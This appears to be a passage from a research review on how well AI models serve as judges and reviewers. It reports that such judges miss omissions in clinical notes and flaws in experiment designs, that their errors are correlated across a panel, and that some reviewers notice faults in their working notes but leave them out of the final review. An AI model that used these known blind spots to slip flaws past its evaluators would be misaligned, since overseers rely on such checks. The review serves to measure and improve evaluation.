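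Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit on AbsenceBench, where models compare a document with a copy that lacks some lines. With "thinking" modes turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 69.6%. They describe this as an average improvement of 7.9%, or about five percentage points. Thinking used about 8,000 extra tokens per document, more than the original and the copy contain together.

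Only one of the two models, Claude, was also tested on inserted lines. It found nearly all of them in poems, so any gain on deleted lines would have narrowed the gap, but Claude did slightly worse on deleted lines with thinking than without it. These were early reasoning models, though, so their results are weak evidence of how current ones would do with the same budget.

The best evidence for this view comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave models 15 words and a rule such as "has at least eight letters". In one task the models judged a single word at a time, and in the other they listed every word that fit the rule. Both tasks use the same knowledge, so if a model judges each word correctly but leaves some fitting words off the list, its errors are omissions.

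Increasing model size alone did not close the gap between judging and listing. From the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 72-billion-parameter one, scores for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and scores for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so the gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.29. A newer generation of Qwen models scored higher on both tasks, but the gap stayed the same.

Reasoning had a much larger effect. Turning on reasoning with a low budget raised GPT-5.1's score for listing from 0.673 to 0.976 and shrank its gap from 0.259 to 0.008, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from 0.080 to 0.035. This is probably because a model that can reason before answering can apply the rule to one word at a time, so listing becomes a series of easy judgments.

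Chen and colleagues then tried a task with no such rule. The models read a description of a program and wrote tests that should accept every correct version and reject the faulty ones. The researchers again compared each model's performance with its accuracy at judging individual programs.

| Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

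Reasoning greatly reduced the gap for Opus but did not eliminate it. It did not reduce the gap for GPT-5.1, and the apparent increase may be due to chance, since there were only 80 problems. The tests that models wrote tended to reject correct programs for failing to meet requirements that were not in the description, and longer reasoning can add more of these requirements.

Both tasks involve writing an answer key or a set of tests, which is not quite the same as reviewing one, but they still suggest when longer reasoning should help a reviewer. If the judge has a finite list of candidates and a clear rule for each, it can work through them and may miss almost nothing. A clinical note meets only the first condition, because the transcript is finite but no simple rule determines which of its statements the note should contain. The partial improvement that Fox and colleagues measured is roughly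 what one would expect from this explanation.

### The measurement that would decide it

On the hopeful view, evaluators will become as good at finding omissions as commission errors as models improve. To test this, researchers could take one important fact in a sound document and make two flawed copies, one with the fact deleted and one with it altered. In the clindamycin case, one copy would omit the allergy and the other would name the wrong antibiotic. The two flaws would then concern the same fact and differ only in kind, and clinicians could confirm that each one matters.

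The researchers would show the copies one at a time to several generations of models, including the best available in late 2026, at several reasoning budgets. The prompt would ask for a general review without naming the fact. For each model and budget, they would set the threshold so that the model flags, say, 5% of sound documents, and compare the detection rates for the two kinds of flaw. This would require several hundred sound documents, because 5% of a small set is only a handful of false alarms.

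The altered facts would also have to be subtle enough that the best models still miss some. Otherwise detection of altered facts would level off near 100%, and the gap would shrink as detection of omissions improved, even if omissions remained much harder to find. If the two detection rates converged below that level, the view that stronger models close the gap would be right about this kind of work. If both rates kept rising but the rate for omissions stayed well behind, stronger models would be better judges overall but still worse at finding omissions than altered facts.

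A rougher version would be cheap to run now. The notes from Fox and colleagues are public, and their reasoning judge cost 4.6 cents a note, so one pass over all 607 flawed and sound notes would cost about $28. The leading models may cost several times more. But the planted commission errors may be too easy for them, and the answers may be in the training data of models trained since the notes were released.

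## Whether stricter instructions, thresholds or more judges improve detection

Stricter instructions or a lower threshold should help a lot if judges miss flaws because they are lenient, but very little if they cannot tell flawed work from sound work.

Research on AI peer review shows signs that reviewers both miss errors and fail to penalise errors they notice. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), researchers changed five numbers in each paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews from each of three Claude models quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the changes lowered the papers' scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. *PaperAnchor* takes this to mean that the reviewers saw the errors and barely penalised them. This may overstate how often they noticed the errors, because a review counted even if it only repeated a wrong number in its summary,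 which a reviewer could do without noticing the contradiction.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews. This is not a false-alarm rate, since a published article may still deserve major revision. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models caught it only 17.0 to 60.5% of the time, which suggests that a harsh reviewer can still miss many flaws.

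Moving the threshold can distinguish between the two explanations. The table uses the earlier bell-curve assumption to show what happens when a judge becomes stricter and flags 20% of sound work instead of 4%.

| Judge's AUC | Detection at 4% false alarms | Detection at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (typical judge of programming feedback) | 25% | 59% |
| 0.58 (best single-prompt judge of omissions in clinical notes) | 7% | 29% |
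| 0.50 (chance) | 4% | 20% |

Detection rises in every row, even for a judge that flags work at random. A higher detection rate is therefore evidence that a remedy works only if the false-alarm rate rose by much less.

### Remedies for missed omissions

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies on their clinical notes. The first three were the choices used to build the eight judges described earlier. The fourth was rewording the prompt of a judge already in commercial use, and the fifth was using a program to search for a better prompt. For the first three, the table gives the average change in paired discrimination over four pairs of judges, and the range of rates before and after.

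| Change | Paired discrimination on omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as support | +0.052 | 1.0–9.6% → 4.7–42.3% | 1.5–8.9% → 5.7–32.1% |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | +0.053 | 9.6–42.3% → 1.0–8.3% | 7.4–32.1% → 1.5–6.5% |
| Combine eight answers instead of using one | +0.036 | 1.0–40.3% → 2.4–42.3% | 1.5–31.8% → 2.1–32.1% |
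| Add an instruction to report omissions | +0.051 | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Search automatically for a better prompt | +0.004 | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

Asking about completeness made the judges flag more notes, both flawed and sound, and asking for a score made them flag fewer of both. With either change, the judges ordered about five more pairs in every hundred correctly, but they were still not usable on single notes.

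Asking the best judge eight times raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 0.585 to 0.634, counting ties as half. The share in which it scored the flawed note strictly lower rose from 27% to 43%, but that overstates the improvement. Most of the rise came from breaking ties, which fell from 63% to 41% of pairs, and some ties broke the wrong way.

Fox and colleagues also checked whether their choice of cutoffs was the problem. They had used 7 or 8 out of 10, which was a little too lenient, since cutoffs between 8.2 and 8.5 best separated the notes with omissions from the sound ones. But when they tried every cutoff that kept false alarms at or below 10%, the best judge still caught only 8.3% of the notes with omissions, while flagging 6.5% of the sound ones.

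The rewording experiment is the exception. The commercial judge detected 16.4% of omissions when its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", 13.1% when the line was deleted, and 25.6% when an explicit instruction to report omissions replaced it. All three versions flagged the same number of sound notes (27 of 224 verdicts). The explicit instruction therefore made the judge better at telling flawed notes from sound ones when it assessed single notes, probably because it changed what the judge looked for and not only how readily it objected. Even with this instruction, the judge missed about three-quarters of the omissions.

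For the automated search, Fox and colleagues used GEPA, which runs a prompt on training examples, has a model read an account of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. They used 45 consultations for learning, 20 for deciding which rewrites to keep, and 47 for a single final test. The best rewrite of their strongest judge's prompt scored well enough on the 20 consultations to be kept. On the final 47, it improved paired discrimination by only 0.004, while chance alone could change the figure by about 0.06. With the rewritten prompt, the judge caught 11 of 131 omissions, compared with 17 with the original.

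A second target, a judge that checks a list of facts one at a time, gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations and then lost 2.3 on the final 47. The apparent gain came from only 11 pairs, of which 8 improved and 3 got worse. Anyone who tunes a judge on a few dozen examples and reports the result on those same examples could easily mistake a gain like this for a real improvement.

Prompt search may still be useful despite these failures, because the candidate prompts were tested without any reasoning. As the previous section described, the winning prompt from an earlier search did considerably better once the model was allowed to reason. Fox and colleagues did not run a search that allowed reasoning for every candidate.

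### A completeness clause with nothing to find

Fox and colleagues tested the first remedy again on 300 texts from MEDEC, the collection in which physicians had labelled the errors. Of these texts, 156 contained an error. The two prompts they used were identical except that one included an instruction for the judge to check for completeness.

With the clause about omissions, the judge caught 14 more errors, raising detection from 87.8% to 96.8%. It also wrongly flagged 29 more sound texts, raising false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. None of the errors in MEDEC is an omission, so the gain could not have come from finding omissions.

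The clause made the judge more likely to flag sound and flawed texts alike. The AUC was 0.800 without the clause and 0.811 with it, and the two versions had the same detection rate when each was set to flag 10% of sound texts.

The same experiment shows that adjusting the threshold is worthwhile for the errors in MEDEC. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the judge with the clause caught 51.3% of them, so its users can choose between catching half the errors at that rate and catching nearly all of them with many false alarms. The same judge offers no such choice for omissions in clinical notes. On this evidence, judges of clinical text can recognise many commission errors and may fail to flag them only because of where the threshold is set, but they mostly cannot recognise omissions.

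### An independent test on medical answers

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in an independent study, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, which tested whether judges can tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient omits something important. They used three models and several scoring schemes on two datasets. In HealthBench, clinicians had written criteria for each question, and an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of them. In MedExpert, clinicians had marked omissions in 540 answers and rated the harm each omission could cause.

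The researchers then strengthened the prompts by adding examples graded by clinicians, an instruction to search for missing information, and a four-step procedure for doing so. The table shows the effect on HealthBench for two of the models. The rates for complete answers are calculated from the reported precision and recall, given that 77% of the answers were incomplete.

| Judge and scale | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | AUC |
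|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 3 points | 4% → 47% | 1% → 28% | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 5 points | 27% → 68% | 9% → 47% | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, 3 points | 39% → 57% | 16% → 42% | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, 5 points | 68% → 84% | 37% → 66% | 0.66 → 0.62 |

Detection rose in all four rows, but false alarms rose by a similar amount, and discrimination stayed the same or fell in three of them. DeLucia and colleagues describe the AUC as flat in all cases, but it rose in the first row. Llama had originally called almost every answer in that row complete, so its scores varied too little to separate complete answers from incomplete ones. The stronger prompt probably just spread the scores out.

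On MedExpert, no combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUC of 0.56. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini with a checklist caught every incomplete answer. But only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole collection, so a flag gave no information about whether an answer was incomplete.

DeLucia and colleagues also calculated what a hospital would gain by using these judges to decide which answers clinicians should read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90 to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

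Even when a judge agreed with the clinician that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time, so correct verdicts were often luck. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was missing advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Judges missed the omission entirely in 49 to 77% of the incomplete answers they passed. Those cases were failures of ability, though leniency may explain some of the rest.

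These results probably understate what a good judge could do. GPT-4.1, rather than a clinician, decided which criteria each HealthBench answer met, and errors in those labels would pull every judge's AUC towards 0.5. Also, none of the three judges was a leading model by late 2026. But label errors would not make detection and false alarms rise together when the prompt changes.

### Why more judges add so little

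In the programming study, Jain and colleagues tested whether combining judges would catch flaws that a single judge misses. A majority vote of all 14 judges detected 19.2% of the invalid feedback, less than some of them detected alone. Most of the judges missed most of the errors, so a majority seldom voted against a bad item.

They then tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Detection rose to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. In the earlier example of a thousand outputs, the veto would catch 23 of the 75 invalid ones, only four more than a single typical judge, and would wrongly flag about 42 valid ones instead of 37. They also used labelled data to choose the threshold of four, so another task would need its own labelled examples to set it.

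The result would have been far better if the judges had made their mistakes independently. If 14 independent judges each flagged 25% of invalid items and 4% of valid ones, a four-vote veto would catch 48% of the invalid items and wrongly flag about 0.2% of the valid ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much judges lose by making the same mistakes. Suppose that each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The average of their errors then has variance

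σ² [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if the correlation between them, φ, is 0, but to only one if φ is 1. As the number of judges, k, grows, the effective number of independent judges, n, approaches 1/φ and never exceeds it, so adding judges cannot make up for a high correlation.

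Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. This implies that the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and that adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

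Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about these sentences. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. The nine-model panel was also worth about two judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

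Peer review is a more realistic test because reviewers have to find the faults themselves. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with the human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. All eight models together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

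Even with their reviews pooled, the eight models missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers raised. Another group of people would have missed some of these too, because people raise different points about the same paper. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than the miss rate is. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out the missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None of them both made the model reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

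Agreement between models cannot reveal the faults that all of them miss. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that searched companies' annual reports for loan terms that set a financial threshold. Other models then read a sample of the reports in full. Based on this check, all four systems missed the term in an estimated one of every eight reports that contained one. Accepting a flag from any one system would therefore find at most 88% of the reports with such a term. The true figure could be lower, since the checking models may have missed some of the same terms.

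Choosing stronger judges may not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

Panels do better when each member names specific faults and someone combines the lists. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Combining lists helped much more than voting did, because a fault that one system finds stays on the combined list even if the others miss it.

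The combined list also keeps the false complaints. Litvak did not count them, so the 93 could reflect better coverage, a lower threshold, or both. The list is still useful if a person can check each item quickly, as with a wrong number in a table.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Seven is a small number, but this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if half of the planted errors had been omissions, seven errors missed at random would all be omissions less than 1% of the time. Adding reviewers helped catch errors that at least one of them could detect, but none of them detected these omissions.

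### Correcting an average score

A judge with poor detection can still help to estimate how much of a system's output is valid. Let v be the true share of valid outputs, A the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and D its detection rate. The judge accepts a share A of the valid outputs and wrongly accepts a share 1 − D of the invalid ones, so the share it accepts overall is

p = vA + (1 − v)(1 − D).

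Collecting the terms that contain v gives

p = (1 − D) + v(A + D − 1),

and solving for v gives

v = (p + D − 1) / (A + D − 1).

The true rate equals (observed acceptance rate + detection rate − 1) / (detection rate + acceptance rate for valid work − 1). Lee and colleagues credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests.

In the example of a thousand outputs, the judge accepted 94.4%, D was 0.25 and A was 0.96. The numerator is therefore 0.194 and the denominator 0.21. Dividing them gives 0.924, which differs from the true share of 0.925 only because of rounding.

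Dividing by 0.21 multiplies every error in the acceptance rate, p, by about 4.8. Rounding p from 0.94425 to 0.944 therefore changes the corrected share by 0.0012. With a thousand outputs, chance alone makes p uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way (a 95% interval), so the corrected share is uncertain by about 7 points even if someone knows A and D exactly.

In practice, people have to estimate both rates from labelled examples. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

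[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)² D(1 − D)/m₀ + v² A(1 − A)/m₁ ] / (A + D − 1)²,

where n is the number of outputs judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled invalid and valid examples. With 100 of each, the uncertainty in this example grows to about 18 points either way. Someone who ignored the judge and labelled 200 random outputs by hand would get within about 4 points. Correcting a judge this weak is worse than not using it.

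Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of A, because most of the outputs are valid. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding whichever kind of example would reduce the uncertainty most. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's rates and the true share together, and restrict the rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled examples. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately.

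Neither method helps when a judge's detection rate is close to its false-alarm rate. One of the judges of clinical notes flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of sound ones. The correction would divide by the difference between these rates, 0.007, which would multiply every error by more than 140.

Jain and colleagues got better results by fitting the same equation to many systems and judges at once. The same 14 models wrote feedback and judged it, which gave 196 acceptance rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns. With human labels for the feedback from five of the models, their largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto.

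Their method assumes that a judge's detection rate is the same for every system it evaluates, which may not hold when a new system makes subtler mistakes. If the judge in the example caught only 10% of a new system's invalid outputs but the correction still used 25%, the corrected estimate would be 97.9% valid for a system that was actually 92.5% valid.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the average, not individual verdicts, because the formula uses only the number of outputs the judge accepted. The formula would give the same result if the judge had accepted a different 944 outputs.

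## Whether flaws in what is written are missed as often as omissions

In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, judges found commission errors far more easily than omissions. Many of those errors contradicted something in the transcript, such as a dose. A research design can be flawed without contradicting anything, because every sentence can be true and sensible while the experiment still fails to support its conclusion. If judges miss such flaws about as often as they miss omissions, they struggle to find any flaw that looks plausible.

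In an early study, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) took answers written by language models and made 2,400 damaged versions, each with worse facts, reasoning, coherence or compliance with instructions. The five models they tested as evaluators missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average, though they did better with a reference answer. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still test AI judges by damaging sound work in a known way and checking whether the judge notices.

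### Flawed experiment designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) applied this method to machine learning experiments. They started with papers that three leading conferences had chosen for talks or special mention. For each paper, a model listed the facts of one important experiment and turned the list into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. It then planned a single methodological flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text.

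Automated checks rejected a pair if the original proposal misreported the paper, if the edit did not change the experiment someone would run, or if a reader would need the paper to see the flaw. The researchers also removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved, which left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers.

The most common flaw, in 20.5% of pairs, was a confounded comparison, where the edit changes something else along with the method under test, so nobody can tell which change produced the result. Other edits used a metric that doesn't match the claim, gave one method more tuning than another, or removed the conditions in which the method could help, as testing a memory aid on tasks that need no memory would. Some experiments relied on a theorem whose conditions no longer held (7.8%) or let test data leak into the method (2.8%).

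The judge was given the research question and both designs, and asked to choose the sounder one. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs. It scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% with the unanswered pairs counted as errors.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, although it had planted the flaws itself. In 871 pairs, it chose correctly when the designs came in one order but preferred the flawed design when they came in the other. Another model checked its reasoning for the correct choices and found that in 801 of these pairs, about 43% of the whole benchmark, Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw and explained why it mattered.

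Models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound design came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model then judges the sound one.

When models chose flawed designs, some mistook specific detail for rigour. One model acknowledged that a design leaked some supervision into the experiment, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak, while the original left the procedure unspecified. Some treated common practice in the field as evidence that a design was valid. Others repeated the flawed proposal's own justification, or recalled the original paper incorrectly and concluded that the flawed version matched it.

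Models also gave contradictory judgements. One criticised a design for leaving failures out of a win rate, then praised the same exclusion when the designs were presented in the opposite order. In other cases, a model criticised both designs but did not identify which problem was decisive.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt said that one design contained a planted flaw, and better still when it named the kind of flaw. This resembles asking a judge of clinical notes about the allergy by name. But one of the two designs was always flawed, so the experiment can't show how often a judge looking for a particular flaw, such as a confounded comparison, would wrongly report it in a sound design.

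#### Without the sound twin

A real reviewer has no sound version of the proposal to compare with the flawed one. Ebadian and colleagues therefore took 1,000 of the pairs and had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. They calculated paired discrimination from these scores, as Fox and colleagues did for clinical notes.

Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it saw both designs. Opus 5 scored highest, at 68.8%, where chance is 50%. The table compares this with the earlier results for the best single-prompt judge of clinical text.

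| Fault | Judge | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Commission errors planted in clinical notes | GPT-family, no reasoning | 0.94 |
| Errors that physicians labelled in MEDEC | GPT-family, no reasoning | 0.83 |
| Flaws planted in experiment designs | Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 0.69 |
| Facts completely missing from clinical notes | GPT-family, no reasoning | 0.69 |

Flaws in the text of an experiment design were about as hard for a strong reasoning model to find as missing facts were for a cheap, quick judge. The two scores match to two decimal places only by coincidence, and the comparison is rough because removing the easy pairs lowered the score for experiment designs, while using a stronger model raised it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges are good at finding errors of commission in general.

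Some of the planted flaws may not have been flaws. Reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, mostly ones that strong models had got wrong, and judged 166 of them valid. In most of the rest, they thought the change was a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Weighted to match the whole benchmark, an estimated 86% of pairs are valid, with a range of 81 to 91%. Each pair had only one reviewer, who knew that one of the designs had been altered.

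If Opus 5 scored at chance on the 14% of pairs that were invalid, its score on the valid ones would be about 0.72, which is still low. Labels matter more for the hardest pairs. Of the pairs that three strong models all missed, reviewers judged only 66% valid, so about a third of these apparent misses may be reasonable disagreements about method.

### Harsh reviewers that miss the flaw

AI evaluators can judge written work harshly and still miss its flaws. Most of the reviews that Hamroun collected from four models for published articles recommended major revision or rejection, yet the models missed many of the flaws planted in the same articles. The models also varied widely in harshness, with one making these recommendations in 17.5% of its reviews and another in all of them.

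A reviewer can be harsh and still miss a flaw, because recommending revision and identifying a fault are different tasks. If a model recommends major revision for every article, an editor can't use that recommendation to tell whether an article contains a planted flaw. To be useful, the review has to include an objection that identifies the actual fault.

Many objections suit almost any study, such as a request for a larger sample or more cautious conclusions. A model can fill a review with such objections without checking whether the statistical test fits the data. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) describes a survey of authors at a large AI conference that had used AI reviews. Respondents ranked nitpicking among the reviews' three main weaknesses, along with weak judgement of the big picture and excessive length.

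The number of comments a reviewer makes is a poor guide to how many faults it finds. In the psychology papers where Litvak planted 100 errors, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments without reasoning and caught 66 of the errors. With a high level of reasoning, it made 27% fewer comments and caught 71. The five-error difference is too small to mean much, but the extra 192 comments made without reasoning clearly did not help it find more errors. Across systems, however, those that made more comments did tend to catch more.

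A reviewer may also notice a fault and leave it out of the review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on 115 papers. Dycke and Gurevych had planted one error in each paper, affecting a finding, a result or a conclusion. An error counted as detected only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, caught 27% of the errors. Two systems using a model with 397 billion parameters caught 21% and 15%.

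The best system's working notes mentioned some of the errors that its final review "missed". A fault's absence from a review is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't notice it. Some of these misses are closer to leniency than to failing to notice, even when the overall verdict is harsh.

### What finding the flaw requires

Studies of whole papers show that AI reviewers now find some written flaws fairly easily. In an earlier study, *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages in papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference so that a central claim no longer held, which produced 713 papers with one planted error each. The models then had to list the passages most likely to contain a major error.

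GPT-5 did best. Its top three passages included the planted error in 19.2% of papers and its top ten in 39.1%, so much of its success depended on how many guesses it could make. Most of the other passages a person would have to check would be unrelated to the error.

Newer models did much better on a different set of planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. With a long, detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 61.3% of the errors in the astrophysics preprints and 81.1% of those in the machine learning preprints. Most of the systems tested had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers.

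Some AI reviewers made specifically for research papers did far worse. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of errors planted in long machine learning papers, includes a detector based on a 14-billion-parameter model. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran that detector on their own set of papers, it caught no more than 2.8% of the errors, even in machine learning. A small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews did no better.

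Detection rates varied widely by kind of error. GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the numerical errors in machine learning papers, such as a number in the abstract that disagrees with the results section, but only 58% of the citation errors, such as a claim that reverses what the cited paper found. In astrophysics, the rates were 80% and 18%.

The difference is probably due to missing information, because a reviewer can find a numerical contradiction within the paper but needs to know the cited work to recognize a false citation. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, retrieves and reads the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical still missed more than half of these errors, so access to the sources was not the only difficulty. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know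 the literature already.

Some flaws leave no evidence in any published text. For example, if an automated research system tried ten variants of an experiment and reported only the best, every sentence in its paper could still be true. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes work by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in research produced by two such systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with records of how the systems had done the work.

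The table sorts these results by what the reviewer needs in order to find the flaw. The rows use different measures, so only large differences between their results mean much.

| What the reviewer needs | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two passages to compare | The abstract and the body give different numbers | GPT-5.5 caught 80% in astrophysics, 91% in machine learning |
| A derivation it can redo | An equation has a plus sign instead of a minus | GPT-5.5 caught 76% and 91% |
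| Knowledge of another source | The paper reverses a cited conclusion | GPT-5.5 caught 18% and 58% |
| A grasp of the experiment's purpose | Two things change at once in a comparison | Opus 5 had a paired discrimination of 0.69 (chance is 0.50) |
| Records of what was done | The manuscript hides a failure in the method | Audits of the manuscript were right 54% of the time (chance is 50%) |

Judges do best at finding a flaw when the paper itself contains the evidence of it. They do much worse when they have to supply the standard that the work violates. Either kind of flaw can be an error in what is written or an omission.

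#### Flaws that behave like omissions

For example, suppose a paper reports that patients recovered after taking a drug, but the study had no untreated control group. Nothing in the paper is false. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to consider what the study is meant to show, realise that the patients might have recovered anyway, and notice that nothing in the design rules this out. Finding the missing clindamycin allergy takes similar steps.

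Now suppose the study had an untreated group, but those patients were 20 years older than the treated ones. This is formally an error of commission, since the paper gives both ages. But finding it is much like finding an omission, because the reviewer has to work out that the groups should be comparable, and no other sentence in the paper will contradict the ages. Many of the flaws in *Tampered ML* are of this kind, including the confounded comparisons and the tests that remove the conditions in which a method could help.

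Reporting only the best of several results without disclosing the selection is even closer to an omission, because the manuscript lacks the facts needed to expose it. A stronger reviewer could ask for the records but could not reliably infer their contents from the paper alone.

A judge can catch a wrong dose or a contradictory percentage just by comparing two statements. This may be why the gap between commission errors and omissions was so large in clinical notes.

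Omissions still seem harder for AI evaluators to catch than most written flaws in the same papers. The models caught nearly all of the first errors Litvak planted, so he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the test difficult. One deletion removed a paper's statements about preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. None of the systems pointed this out.

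*PaperAnchor* compared the two kinds of fault more directly, by either falsifying or deleting the same five numbers in a paper's text. For all three Claude models, deleting the numbers lowered the review score slightly less than falsifying them, though neither change had much effect. Even when the researchers removed the experiments and every table, Opus's score fell by only about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet's by about 2.5, and Haiku's not at all. These are changes in score rather than detection rates, so the models may have detected more faults than their scores reflect.

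### Planted and natural errors

Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted, which may differ from the ones that authors make. Someone who changes a number in an abstract usually leaves the correct number in a table, and AI reviewers find such contradictions most easily. An author who misunderstands a method is more likely to repeat the mistake throughout, which leaves the paper consistent. Planted errors could therefore make AI reviewers look better than they are. Selection can make them look worse. *Tampered ML*, for example, removed pairs that models found easy.

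*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 natural errors from 83 papers, each acknowledged by the paper's authors or confirmed by a retraction notice. The best model at the time found 21.1% of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested a newer model on the faulty equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to the model caught more than half of these.

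This is progress, but it is hard to say how much. The 21.1% appears to cover all the errors in SPOT, which largely involve images, such as duplicated figures, while the newer result covers only errors in equations and proofs. The newer model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training.

Natural errors are not a fair sample of all errors either, because someone has to find an error before it can enter a benchmark. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes the SPOT errors as self-contained, meaning they can be found from the paper alone. That excludes many flaws that can be found only by checking other sources or unpublished records. A missing control might not lead to a retraction, either because nobody notices it or because readers only argue about how much it matters.

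Error labels can also be vague or incomplete. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested models on papers that their authors had withdrawn, but Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error. The papers in SPOT may also contain errors that nobody has recorded. Researchers who plant errors know what they changed, but the papers they use may still contain other, unrecorded errors.

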